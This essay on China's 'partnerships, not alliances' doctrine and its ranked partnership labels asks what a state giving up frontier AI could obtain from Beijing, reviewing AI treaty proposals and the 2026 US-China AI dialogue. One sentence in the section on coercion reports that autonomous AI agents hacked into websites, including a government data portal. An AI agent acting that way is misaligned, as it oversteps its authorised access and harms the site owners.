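# China's non-alliance doctrine and its ranked partnerships as an offer to states asked to forgo frontier AI

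## What would a state asked to forgo frontier AI want from a powerful partner?

Since 1982 the People's Republic of China has followed a policy of non-alliance, which means it does not enter military alliances. The official phrase is "partnerships, not alliances" (*jieban bu jiemeng*). Its 1961 defence treaty with North Korea remains in force. Most of its other close relationships carry an official partnership label, such as "strategic partnership" or "comprehensive strategic partnership". Labels containing the word "all-weather" are among the highest, and for a long time Pakistan was the only all-weather partner. Beijing has also added the phrase "community with a shared future" to some relationships, to mark support for its view of world order. Governments usually announce these labels and phrases in a joint statement, a published political declaration that is not normally legally binding.

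The old question of what such a partnership is worth in a crisis now also applies to artificial intelligence. Some researchers want most or all states to stop building the most capable AI systems. A government that agreed would give up a possible source of wealth and military strength, perhaps while others kept theirs. It would want something in return, and China is one of the two states best placed to offer it.

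### What the state would give up

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, together with the computing power and skills needed to train them. A state that forgoes it agrees not to train or acquire its own, but could still run its hospitals, its tax office and parts of its army on models that others trained.

How much a state gives up depends on the wording of the agreement. A ban on large training runs demands the least. Laws can define a large run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes; the European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The state keeps its data centres and engineers, so it could probably start a forbidden run soon after the agreement collapsed. A limit on computing power is more restrictive. It caps the advanced chips that a country may own or gather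 in one place, and since very few companies make such chips, a state that had given them up could not quickly replace them. A ban on certain kinds of research extends to universities and is the most difficult to check.

Any serious agreement would also have to settle whether downloading an open-weight model counts as "acquiring" it. Such a model's trained parameters are published, so others can run and copy it without the developer's consent. If a developer released a frontier system this way, a state could download what it had promised not to build.

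Most governments would give up little today by promising to forgo frontier AI, because they could not pay for a frontier training run anyway. The few middle-sized states with the money, electricity and engineers to try would give up much more, so they can ask a powerful partner for more in return.

### What the published proposals offer in return

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty, contains a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968. The chemical convention bans the weapons for every member, while the nuclear treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to go without nuclear weapons. In exchange, those members got access to civil nuclear technology and a commitment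 from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty's text does not promise to defend any member.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a fuller plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would keep access to current, safe AI applications. Much of the scheme consists of verification because the parties do not trust one another.

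Under this arrangement the great powers would stop too, so a smaller state's main gain would be no longer having to fear that a rival was about to develop frontier AI first. The argument is good if verification works. Even then, the two leading states would probably keep more chips and experienced engineers than anyone else, and could restart soonest if the agreement broke down.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under their central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, when a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking the data centres. They think this already describes the position of the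 AI superpowers. They also want states to keep weaponizable AI out of the hands of rogue actors and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI.

A state that holds back under this arrangement does so because it expects sabotage, and its reward is mostly to be left alone. The mutual threat of sabotage might steady relations between Washington and Beijing, but middle-sized countries can't rely on it, since it is hard to see Brazil or Saudi Arabia threatening a data centre in Texas. Such countries might want a protector even while they are still deciding whether to build frontier AI.

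### Where the diplomacy stands

No government has publicly accepted a bargain of this kind. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and a year later it still does not. President Donald Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

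The two leading AI powers do talk to each other about AI. After Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first round in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry places it under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

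Xi then went to Washington, and both governments published the outcome. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the substance is the same. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel.

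The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On AI, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the summit contains this, and an unpublished understanding described by one side is a weak basis for further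 commitments.

The two governments then set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN reported. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release, and a fourth Trump-Xi summit of the year is expected in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

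None of this involves asking a third country to forgo anything, or offering it anything, and some of the advice given to the negotiators would keep it that way. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves out export controls, open-source policy and access to US models. The stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva is a reason for keeping the agenda modest, but access to models is one of the first things a third state would ask about. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, suggests a common grading of AI risks and firm rules for reporting incidents. It also calls for more countries to be heard, but doesn't explain how.

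### Five things to ask for

If a state were asked to forgo frontier AI, it could ask a powerful partner for defence, arms and intelligence, access to AI, a promise that nobody will coerce it with AI, and a voice in the rules. The partner could grant one of these and refuse the rest, and some would be a much greater burden on it than others.

Defence is the most expensive thing a state might want from a partner, and commitments to provide it vary in strength. An alliance is a treaty that obliges a state to give military help to another if it is attacked. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, for example, members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides for itself what action is necessary. Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on another state by threatening to respond on its behalf, as the United States does for Japan, partly with its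 nuclear weapons.

A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state if it is attacked or threatened with a given weapon. In 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave one to the non-nuclear members of the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The assurance was weak because they promised only to seek immediate action in the United Nations Security Council, where each held a veto. A consultation clause is weaker still, since it obliges treaty members to talk if one of them is threatened, but not to fight. Poland invoked such a clause, Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. Talks followed, and then extra air patrols.

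A state that gave up frontier AI would have to examine closely which attacks would trigger a partner's promise to defend it. An attacker with superior AI might never send forces across the border. NATO's leaders agreed only in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and the parties to a new guarantee would need to specify whether an attack on a power grid or a banking system counts.

A partner can also supply arms and intelligence without joining the fighting, as the United States and European governments have done for Ukraine since 2022. This help is easier to get than an alliance because it requires no treaty and the supplier can increase or cut it at will, which also makes it easier to lose. For a state without frontier AI, the most useful supplies might be early warning of intrusions and software to repair the damage.

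A state that forgoes frontier AI could ask for access to a partner's AI, the closest substitute for what it gives up. This could mean using the partner's models, chips or data centres. A partner that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access. A state can keep an open-weight model it has copied, but the model falls behind as newer ones appear. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, so Beijing would already have something to offer.

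The promise about coercion also has a nuclear precedent in the negative security assurance, a promise not to use a given weapon against a state. In 1978 the United States gave one to non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an exception if a state associated with a nuclear power attacked the United States or its allies. An AI version might cover breaking into government networks, manipulating elections, and threatening to cut off a service the country had come to depend on.

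A breach of a promise not to attack with AI would be much harder to prove than a nuclear strike. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other, after a similar incident between them, that no deliberate attack was under way. A small state would face the same doubt with fewer ways to settle it. If a powerful partner called an intrusion an accident, that could be true, or it could be a cover for a broken promise.

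A voice in the rules would determine who sets the limit on training, who judges violations, and who may later change the limit, even though it sounds like the softest of the five. The chip trade already shows what happens without one. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. Washington wrote the rule, which also affects businesses in third countries.

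All five requests share a difficulty. The state would give up frontier AI early, while the partner might not have to do its part until years later, under other leaders. The state therefore needs a credible promise, meaning one that the partner will probably still find worth keeping when it becomes a burden.

### Sole patron or joint guarantor

China could be the only power making promises in such a bargain, most likely to a state that has poor relations with the United States or does not want to depend on it. That state would have to deal with only one government and understand only one set of interests. But it would be asking for protection from a government whose settled policy is to sign no alliances, and it would have no other patron to turn to if China lost interest.

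China and the United States could be joint guarantors, which is the natural arrangement if the two lead the coalition that Scher and colleagues have in mind. The two powers most able to coerce a country with AI would then both have promised not to, and the country would not have to choose between them. But the guarantee would depend on their getting along. Each could excuse its own breach by pointing to the other's, so a quarrel over Taiwan or chips might undo both promises. And if the two agreed on something at a small country's expense, that country would have no third power of the same weight to turn to.

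## Why has China refused alliances since 1982?

Communist China began with an alliance. Mao Zedong travelled to Moscow in December 1949, two months after he proclaimed the People's Republic, and stayed until February, when China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year defence treaty. Each promised the other immediate military help against an attack by Japan or any state allied with Japan, which in practice meant the United States. The failure of that treaty explains much of China's later refusal of alliances, and a looser understanding with Washington that also disappointed Beijing explains some of it.

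### The Soviet treaty and the American understanding

In 1958 Mao shelled islands that the rival Chinese government on Taiwan controlled. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to back him publicly against the United States in a confrontation Khrushchev had not chosen. In 1959 Khrushchev cancelled a promise to supply a sample atomic bomb, and in 1960 he withdrew Soviet specialists from China. By 1969 soldiers of the two allies were killing each other over an island in the Ussuri River. Their alliance treaty formally remained in force until 1980, when Beijing let it lapse.

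Fear of the Soviet Union had meanwhile drawn China towards the United States. After President Richard Nixon's visit in 1972, the two countries worked together against Moscow without a treaty. In January 1979 Deng Xiaoping, China's new leader in all but title, visited Washington and sought an informal alliance to support his imminent invasion of Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The United States kept cooperating with China against the Soviet Union into the 1980s, but Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979 and American arms sales to Taiwan continued.

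### What the party decided in 1982

In his *Opening Speech At the Twelfth National Congress* (1982), given on 1 September, Deng told Communist Party delegates that the Chinese people valued their independence even more than friendship with other countries, and that no foreign country should expect China to be its vassal. Hu Yaobang, the party's general secretary, then said in the main report that China "never attaches itself to any big power or group of powers".

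Hu complained that the Soviet Union had massed troops on China's borders, supported Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia and invaded Afghanistan, and that the United States was infringing on Chinese sovereignty by arming Taiwan. He offered better relations with either country if it changed its conduct. He said that China would deal with every country, socialist or not, on the basis of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India had written into an agreement in 1954. The principles are respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence.

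Hu's chapter on foreign policy never explicitly rules out alliances. He also promised support to the Cambodians fighting Vietnam and the Afghans fighting the Soviet Union, so he wasn't announcing neutrality. Later that month Deng told Japan's prime minister, Zenko Suzuki, that the congress had mostly restated existing policies, with small changes of wording. The explicit refusal came later, as in 1986, when Premier Zhao Ziyang told the national legislature that China would never ally with either superpower. Dating the doctrine to 1982 is still reasonable, because the party formally endorsed independence from both superpowers that year.

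Some Chinese writers date the principle to before 1982. *Blossoming Partnerships* (An, 2015), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, traces it to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. Xiang Haoyu of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, dates it to the 1950s in *What “Partnerships” Does China Have?*, a 2023 article for a party newspaper. Neither date fits easily with China's defence treaty with the Soviet Union, which ran from 1950 to 1980.

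The Chinese term *bu jiemeng* causes some of the confusion because it covers both the refusal of military alliances and the "non-alignment" of countries that kept out of the Cold War blocs. In the 1950s China courted those countries and promoted the Five Principles while it was a Soviet ally.

### Partnerships as the substitute

"Partnership" was once a term of abuse in Chinese politics. According to Decoding China's *Partnership*, an entry in a 2025 dictionary of Chinese political terms, the People's Daily under Mao described "so-called 'partnerships'" as tools of American imperialism. After the economic reforms of the late 1970s, officials began to speak of trade partners and economic partners. On a visit to Brazil in 1985, Zhao Ziyang proposed that the two countries become "friends and partners", and in 1993 Brazil became China's first strategic partner. Russia followed in 1996. In 1997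 China formed a partnership with France and agreed with the United States to work towards one.

China began forming these partnerships after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it no longer had to choose between two superpowers and needed foreign markets. An also points to the example of NATO, which was then signing up countries outside the alliance under its Partnership for Peace. A partnership let Beijing mark a relationship as close without saying what it would do in a war. Xiang counts this as an advantage, writing that an alliance needs a binding covenant, whereas countries can shape a partnership to their own conditions.

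China's government made its broadest pledge in a 2011 white paper on "peaceful development", writing that China "does not form alliance with any other country or group of countries". Zhao's 1986 promise had covered only the superpowers. In the white paper, the government also rejected ideology as a test of whom to befriend and called on states to abandon "confrontation between different alliances".

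Xi Jinping kept the pledge and added a call for a global network of partnerships, with more friends and no alliances. He made the call at a party conference on foreign affairs in Beijing on 28 and 29 November 2014, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Central Conference on Work Relating to Foreign Affairs was Held* (2014) records. An reports that China already had 72 partnerships by then, with 67 countries and five regions or regional organisations. An also admits that some scholars and officials had doubted the non-alliance principle as China grew stronger, and presents the network as the answer to their doubts.

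China's official position is that alliances look for enemies while partnerships make friends. But in the same 2014 speech, as Decoding China notes, Xi also wanted partnerships to increase China's soft power and protect its "geopolitical space". The phrase "partnerships, not alliances" has since become standard, and a version appears in the 2019 defence white paper, alongside a statement that China joins no military bloc.

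The Global Security Initiative extended this language from China's own relationships to world security. Xi launched it at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business leaders in southern China, in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He asked states to respect one another's sovereignty and territorial integrity, keep to the United Nations Charter, settle disputes peacefully and take the "legitimate security concerns" of all countries seriously. He also opposed blocs and the pursuit of security at other states' expense. Russia had made much the same complaint about NATO's enlargement.

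A small state might like the initiative's language on sovereignty but worry about its language on legitimate security concerns. The two conflicted in Ukraine, where Russia cited its security concerns as grounds for invading a sovereign neighbour, and Xi gave no rule for deciding which should prevail. In a concept paper in February 2023, the foreign ministry offered developing countries 5,000 training places for security professionals over five years and proposed an international mechanism, open to all, for governing the security risks of AI. The initiative does not commit China to defend anyone.

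### Do the reasons hold up?

The strongest reason today is fear of entrapment, or being pulled into a war by an ally's quarrel. Yan Xuetong, a Tsinghua University professor and the best-known Chinese critic of non-alliance, accepts that this fear explains the 1982 decision. In *Inside the China-U.S. Competition for Strategic Partners* (2015), he writes that the policy reduced the risk of being dragged into conflicts between other states, especially the two superpowers.

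The Soviet alliance is an odd example of the danger of being drawn into an ally's war, since in 1958 Mao nearly drew Khrushchev into one. Recent wars are better examples. A defence treaty with Iran would have forced China in 2026 to either fight the United States or break its word. Careful drafting could reduce this risk, as it does in NATO's Article 5, but each exception that protected China would make the treaty less valuable to its partner.

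A related worry is that allies lose their freedom of action. The National Interest's *Does China Need Allies?* summarises the reply of a Chinese scholar named Xu, who argues that the United States kept plenty of flexibility in its close alliance with Japan. His example is Henry Kissinger's secret trip to China in 1971, which Washington arranged without consulting Tokyo. That is a fair answer for a country that expects to be the senior ally, but a weaker one for a junior ally, since Japan's government learned of the opening to China minutes before the public did.

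The most practical argument against alliances is trade. *China opposes alliance with any other* (Wu 2015), by Wu Jianmin, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, rebuts the idea that Beijing and Moscow were forming a bloc. It reports that in 2014 China's trade with Russia was $95 billion, about 2 percent of its foreign trade, while its trade with the United States was $540 billion. On those figures, a Russian alliance that cost China much of its American trade would have been a very bad bargain.

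An alliance does not by itself close markets. Japan, South Korea and Germany are American treaty allies and among China's largest trading partners. The danger to trade comes from allying with a state that others are sanctioning or fighting. Staying out of alliances also has not protected China from the controls on advanced chips that the United States introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. The benefit of non-alliance is clearer in regional rivalries. China could help Saudi Arabia and Iran restore relations in 2023 partly because it was not allied with either against the other.

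The argument against blocs is the most familiar in public but the weakest historically. Wu calls military alliances a product of the Cold War that became obsolete when it ended. Xu, in The National Interest's summary, answers that countries have been making alliances for thousands of years. In *Alliances Best Step Against Greater Conflicts* (2016), an interview that Global Times later took down, Yan argues that non-alignment was itself a product of the Cold War, because the movement's first conference met in 1961. He adds that non-alignment suited small and medium-sized states and that no superpower had ever adopted it.

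China's argument against alliances affects its policy even if it is bad history. Yan (2016), in *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, thinks the main obstacle to changing that policy is years of propaganda against alliances. After telling its neighbours for decades that alliances are a relic, China's government would find it embarrassing to sign one.

Deng's own reason, that China must be nobody's vassal, mostly no longer applies. It made sense when China would have been the weaker partner of the Soviet Union or the United States. In almost any alliance China formed today, it would be the stronger partner, and its ally would be the one to fear becoming a vassal.

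### The argument inside China

Yan argues for alliances on the grounds that, without a world government, states that cannot defend themselves need a foreign power to protect them. He says they value military protection above economic aid, and that without a Chinese promise of protection, neighbours fear China will use its forces against them. He thinks non-alliance was the right policy when China was weak and worked for about two decades. But by his count, the United States had about 60 treaty allies in 2015, while China had one, Pakistan.

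He would begin with nearby states: Cambodia, Laos and the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which then consisted of China, Russia and four Central Asian states. In his 2016 interview he proposed capping aid and loans at 1 percent of China's foreign reserves, or about $35 billion for 2015, and shifting the effort to military aid. He said infrastructure lending cannot change the nature of a relationship. He is probably right, because a loan to build a port does not commit the lender to defend the borrower.

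Two parts of Yan's case are weaker. He defines true allies as states that usually have a treaty committing each to defend the other, yet his evidence for calling Pakistan an ally is a joint statement. He also wants China to ally with America's allies, arguing that this would calm both powers, and in the Global Times interview he cites Pakistan as a country that managed to be close to both. Pakistan managed it because the two powers did not disagree about Pakistan. Japan or the Philippines could hardly do the same, since a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea would force them to break one treaty to honour the other. Yan had hoped that the Philippines might change course after its president left office in 2016. The next president, Rodrigo Duterte, leaned towards Beijing, but no alliance followed, and his successor moved back towards Washington.

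Of the critics, Yan also comes closest to the bargain a state would want for giving up frontier AI. Asked in 2016 about North Korea's nuclear test, he said that if the country was not entitled to nuclear weapons, China and the United States should guarantee its security in return for the weapons' removal. This was his own idea, not Beijing's policy, but it shows that a prominent scholar could propose a joint Chinese and American guarantee in return for restraint.

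Defenders of the policy argue largely from independence and from China's experience with the Soviet Union, which the diplomat Wu calls "unpleasant". He lists "no alliance" beside "no expansion" and "no hegemony" as the three refusals of China's foreign policy. He states the principle clearly but does not answer Yan's point that a neighbour may fear a powerful China with no obligations more than one with some.

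Russia has been the hardest case for both camps. *China and Russia* (Zheng 2016) described growing calls in both countries' policy and academic circles for a military alliance. Feng Shaolei of East China Normal University suggested that relations should have no "ceiling". After Russia invaded Ukraine, Liu Weidong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took the opposite view, telling an online seminar that Russia was using the war to take advantage of China and that the Biden administration wanted closer ties between the two. An alliance would result in "mutual exhaustion", he said, according to the American newsletter ChinaTalk. Such bluntness about Russia is unusual in Chinese public debate.

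Feng and He (2024), in *Why will China and Russia not form an alliance?*, look instead at the beliefs of Xi and Vladimir Putin. They argue that the two leaders disagree about whether politics is basically hostile or harmonious, which hinders an alliance, but agree about how best to pursue their goals, which helps them cooperate on particular issues. They contrast this with the United States and Australia, which are like-minded allies. The explanation seems plausible for peacetime, though shared beliefs did not save the alliance between Mao and Khrushchev, and a serious enough threat could matter more than leaders' beliefs.

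Some scholars fall between the two camps and would keep the official line while adding most of the practical content of an alliance. Ruonan Liu and Feng Liu surveyed the debate and found substitutes that included "quasi-alliances", coalitions and strategic partnerships. A quasi-alliance is close security cooperation without a written duty to fight, much like China's relationship with the United States in the 1970s. Liu and Liu expected Beijing to keep non-alliance and pursue such arrangements alongside it.

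That forecast has held. The middle position lets Beijing cooperate militarily with its closest partners while staying free to decide in a crisis how much to support them, so those partners cannot be sure what help they would get.

### Since the wars of 2025 and 2026

Wars involving Pakistan and Iran have given critics of non-alliance new arguments but have not produced an obvious shift towards alliances. An August survey of Chinese academic debate in China Books Review (2026) finds that scholars repeatedly emphasise survival. They want China to protect itself through a volatile period without trying to overthrow the international order. They also want China's foreign relationships to contain the power of America's alliance system and turn its own supposed weaknesses into strengths. Having few allies is an obvious candidate for such a weakness.

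Writers of Chinese background working abroad have interpreted the Iran war differently. *China's Iran strategy an exercise in power without projection* (Jiang, 2026) suggests that the war may be remembered for how Beijing quietly changed the terms of great-power conduct. Howard Zhang, a trustee of the British charity UK-China Transparency, is less admiring in NDTV's *China Will Back Pakistan But Leave Iran Exposed In War*, noting that Beijing gave Iran sympathy and calls for restraint but no security guarantee. Both can be right, because China's restraint can spare it a war with the United States and still be of little use to a partner under bombardment.

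No official text published since the wars is known to have dropped the formula, but practice has changed more than wording. In 1982 Hu told the congress that China did not station a single soldier abroad. In 2017 China opened a naval base in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, and no white paper declared the old foreign policy over. Beijing could similarly broaden what it means by "partnership" without announcing a change.

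### What the doctrine rules out

Read literally, the doctrine rules out any new treaty that would oblige China to fight for another state. Such a treaty is the strongest of the five things a state might ask for in return for forgoing frontier AI. China still has its 1961 treaty with North Korea, but that treaty predates the doctrine, and Beijing has not offered it as a model to others.

The non-alliance doctrine allows China to offer partners arms, intelligence, joint exercises, consultation and access to Chinese AI. It also allows a promise not to attack or coerce a partner, which obliges China only to show restraint. Giving partners a say in making the rules would even fit the language of the Global Security Initiative. A guarantee like the one Yan proposed for North Korea is harder to classify. If China promised in a treaty to defend the state, that would amount to an alliance. A promise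 to take an attack to the United Nations Security Council, like the weak assurance of 1968, would be easier to reconcile with the doctrine.

China's refusal to form alliances is a policy, not a law. Its constitution commits the state to an independent foreign policy and the Five Principles but doesn't mention alliances, so a future leadership could sign a defence treaty without amending the constitution. A state bargaining today could ask for such a treaty, but every Chinese leader since Deng has kept to the policy.

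## How does China rank its partners, and what does a rank show?

A state that cannot get a defence treaty from China can still get a partnership, and China offers partnerships in many grades. China and its partner build each label from a stock of adjectives. Pakistan has an "all-weather strategic cooperative partnership" with China, and Russia has a "comprehensive strategic partnership of coordination for a new era".

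### What the adjectives mean

Xiang describes two layers of adjectives in a partnership label. Words such as "strategic", "cooperative" and "friendly" form the core, and diplomats can add others, such as "comprehensive", "all-round" or "all-weather", to suit the country.

Li and Ye (2019), in *China's emerging partnership network*, take their definitions of "comprehensive" and "strategic" from a 2004 speech in Brussels by Wen Jiabao, then China's premier. By "comprehensive", Wen meant cooperation in economic, technological, cultural and political matters, between peoples as well as governments. By "strategic", he meant that the relationship was important as a whole, stable and long-term, and that differences of ideology or political system would not get in its way. Wen's list did not include defence, but Xiang (2023) includes security in "comprehensive". He adds that countries with a "strategic"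 label also coordinate on international affairs.

Xiang describes "all-weather" partnerships in the warmest terms. He says the label marks an "iron" friendship that can survive changes in the world, in which the two countries support each other abroad and "advance and retreat together". He does not mention military help.

"New era" is a more political phrase. In *PRC Partnership Diplomacy in the New Era*, Mardell (2024) writes that the Communist Party put it into its constitution in 2017 to express the belief that the balance of power is shifting in China's favour. In 2019, Russia became the first country with the phrase in its partnership label. Mardell takes its use in a label as a sign that a country shares Beijing's wish to resist American dominance. That fits Russia and Belarus better than Hungary, which got the phrase in 2024 despite being a NATO member.

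Counting the adjectives in their titles is not a reliable way to compare two of China's partners. Hungary's title, "all-weather comprehensive strategic partnership for a new era", is longer than Pakistan's and seems grander. But Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, and it is hard to imagine Beijing taking a greater risk for Hungary than for Pakistan.

### A ladder built by outsiders

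China has never published a ranking. Xiang writes that China sets no strict conditions for any partnership label, that the two sides settle the wording by consultation, and that no label is superior to another. But he concedes that labels partly reflect how close two countries are. In September 2024, Xi announced that China and African leaders had agreed to "elevate" their relations, which implies that some labels rank higher than others.

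China has no official list of ranks, so scholars have reconstructed the order from the wording, from diplomatic practice and from the way countries move up from one label to the next, but they disagree on the result. Selena Orly's 2026 overview for China Observers, a website that follows China's dealings with central and eastern Europe, describes rankings with four, five and seven levels. The four-level version rises from partnership to comprehensive partnership, strategic partnership and comprehensive strategic partnership. The five-level version adds "strategic cooperative partnership" just below the top. A 2025 study with seven levels puts Russia and several all-weather partners above everyone else, while other researchers treat many labels as tailored to one country. Orly thinks the lack of an official list gives Beijing room to create or upgrade a title as circumstances change.

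The table below uses Xiang's five categories, but Russia has its own row because analysts disagree about where to put it. The labels are those in use in November 2026, and only a few examples are shown for the larger groups.

| Group | Label | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| All-weather or permanent | All-weather strategic cooperative partnership | Pakistan |
| | All-weather comprehensive strategic partnership | Belarus; Hungary and Uzbekistan (both with "for a new era") |
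| | All-weather strategic partnership | Ethiopia, Venezuela |
| | Permanent comprehensive strategic partnership | Kazakhstan |
| Russia | Comprehensive strategic partnership of coordination for a new era | Russia |
| Comprehensive strategic | Comprehensive strategic partnership | Brazil, Egypt, France, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| | Comprehensive strategic cooperative partnership | Kenya, Thailand, Vietnam |
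| Strategic | Strategic partnership | Czech Republic, Iraq, Qatar, Ukraine |
| | Strategic cooperative partnership | South Korea |
| Comprehensive or all-round, without "strategic" | Various | Belgium, Croatia, Israel, Netherlands, Singapore |
| Other partnerships | New-type cooperative partnership | Finland |

Even a single country's label can be uncertain. Xiang lists India as a strategic cooperative partner, but Li and Ye record a 2014 joint statement that moved the relationship towards a "closer developmental partnership". Xiang's article still listed India among China's strategic partners in 2023, three years after Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other in a border clash.

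### Have the labels lost value?

The number of China's partner countries grew from 67 in 2014 to 78 by the end of 2016, by Li and Ye's count. In October 2023 Xiang counted nearly 100 of the 182 countries with which China had diplomatic relations, plus more than ten regions and regional organisations, such as the European Union and the African Union. Xiang's is the latest Chinese count with a clear basis. Orly writes of "well over 100" countries in 2026. Figures as high as 180 also circulate, but they include cooperation agreements that are not partnerships.

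The upper levels have grown fastest. *International Alignment between Interests and Ideology* (Strüver 2016) groups China's 67 partners in 2014 into 29 comprehensive strategic partners, 19 strategic partners and 19 others, so the highest group was already the largest. Xiang's figures for 2023 imply that about 50 countries had some form of comprehensive strategic label. Jamaica, which he gave as an example of an ordinary partnership, has since become a strategic partner.

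Africa shows the change most clearly. Strüver counted eight African partners in 2014, only four with "strategic" in their labels. In September 2024, at a summit in Beijing, China promoted 30 African countries at once, which Mardell calls unprecedented. After that, every African state except Eswatini, which recognises Taiwan, had at least a strategic partnership. The label "strategic partner" now shows little more about an African country than that it recognises Beijing.

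The "all-weather" label spread more slowly. China gave it to Pakistan in 2005. In 2019 it called Kazakhstan a "permanent" partner instead, and Mardell thinks it did so to keep Pakistan's title unique. But Belarus became an all-weather partner in 2022, followed by Venezuela and Ethiopia in 2023 and Uzbekistan and Hungary in 2024.

Mardell found 42 combinations of adjectives in China's partnership titles in 2024, while Li and Ye listed 24 types of partnership for 2016. The two counts may follow slightly different rules, but China has clearly kept inventing titles. One reason may be that the old ones no longer set any partner apart.

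Mardell says that becoming a strategic partner, or moving up to a comprehensive strategic one, has no direct economic or institutional consequences. Decoding China and Strüver both observe that upgrades often bring a broader agenda and more formal arrangements, such as regular meetings between leaders and between ministries. These claims are compatible because the benefits depend on what the two governments agree alongside the new rank. Whether such agreements bind China depends on their wording.

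Li and Ye tested this by checking which of seven subjects, from trade to space, appeared in the official announcements of six partnerships. The announcements for Russia and Pakistan, at the top, covered all seven. Qatar and Ireland were both strategic partners, but Qatar's announcement covered five subjects, including military exchanges, and Ireland's covered only three. Romania's also covered three, though its label lacked the word "strategic", and Belgium's covered two. In this small sample, the highest labels went with wider cooperation, but lower down a country's label was a poor guide to the contents. Li and Ye recorded only whether a subject appeared, not how much China promised.

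Labels also tend to stay in place when relations go bad. China Daily's *China marks ties with Ukraine, pushes peace talks in Munich* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi met his Ukrainian counterpart in Munich in February 2026 and noted the 15th anniversary of the two countries' strategic partnership. By then Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion by Russia, China's most important partner, for almost four years. Orly notes that the Czech Republic has also kept its strategic partnership through a long deterioration in relations, while Bosnia and Herzegovina and Montenegro are fairly close to Beijing without any partnership label. A label is therefore better evidence of what two governments hoped for when they signed than of how they get on now.

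### "Community with a shared future"

As the older partnership titles became common, Beijing increasingly used the phrase "community with a shared future", which officials formerly translated as "community of common destiny". It expresses Xi's vision of a harmonious, interconnected world in which China plays a leading role. The Diplomat's *The Rise of the ‘Community With a Shared Future’* treats the phrase as an extra marker of alignment, separate from the levels of partnership, as does Mardell. A lower-ranked partner can have the phrase while a higher-ranked one lacks it.

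Laos signed an early joint statement using the phrase "community with a shared future" in 2016, and China agreed action plans with Laos and Cambodia in 2019. By Mardell's count, at least 22 countries had such a community with China by September 2024. China has since issued joint statements with Cambodia (April 2025), Mozambique (April 2026), and Togo and Gabon (autumn 2026).

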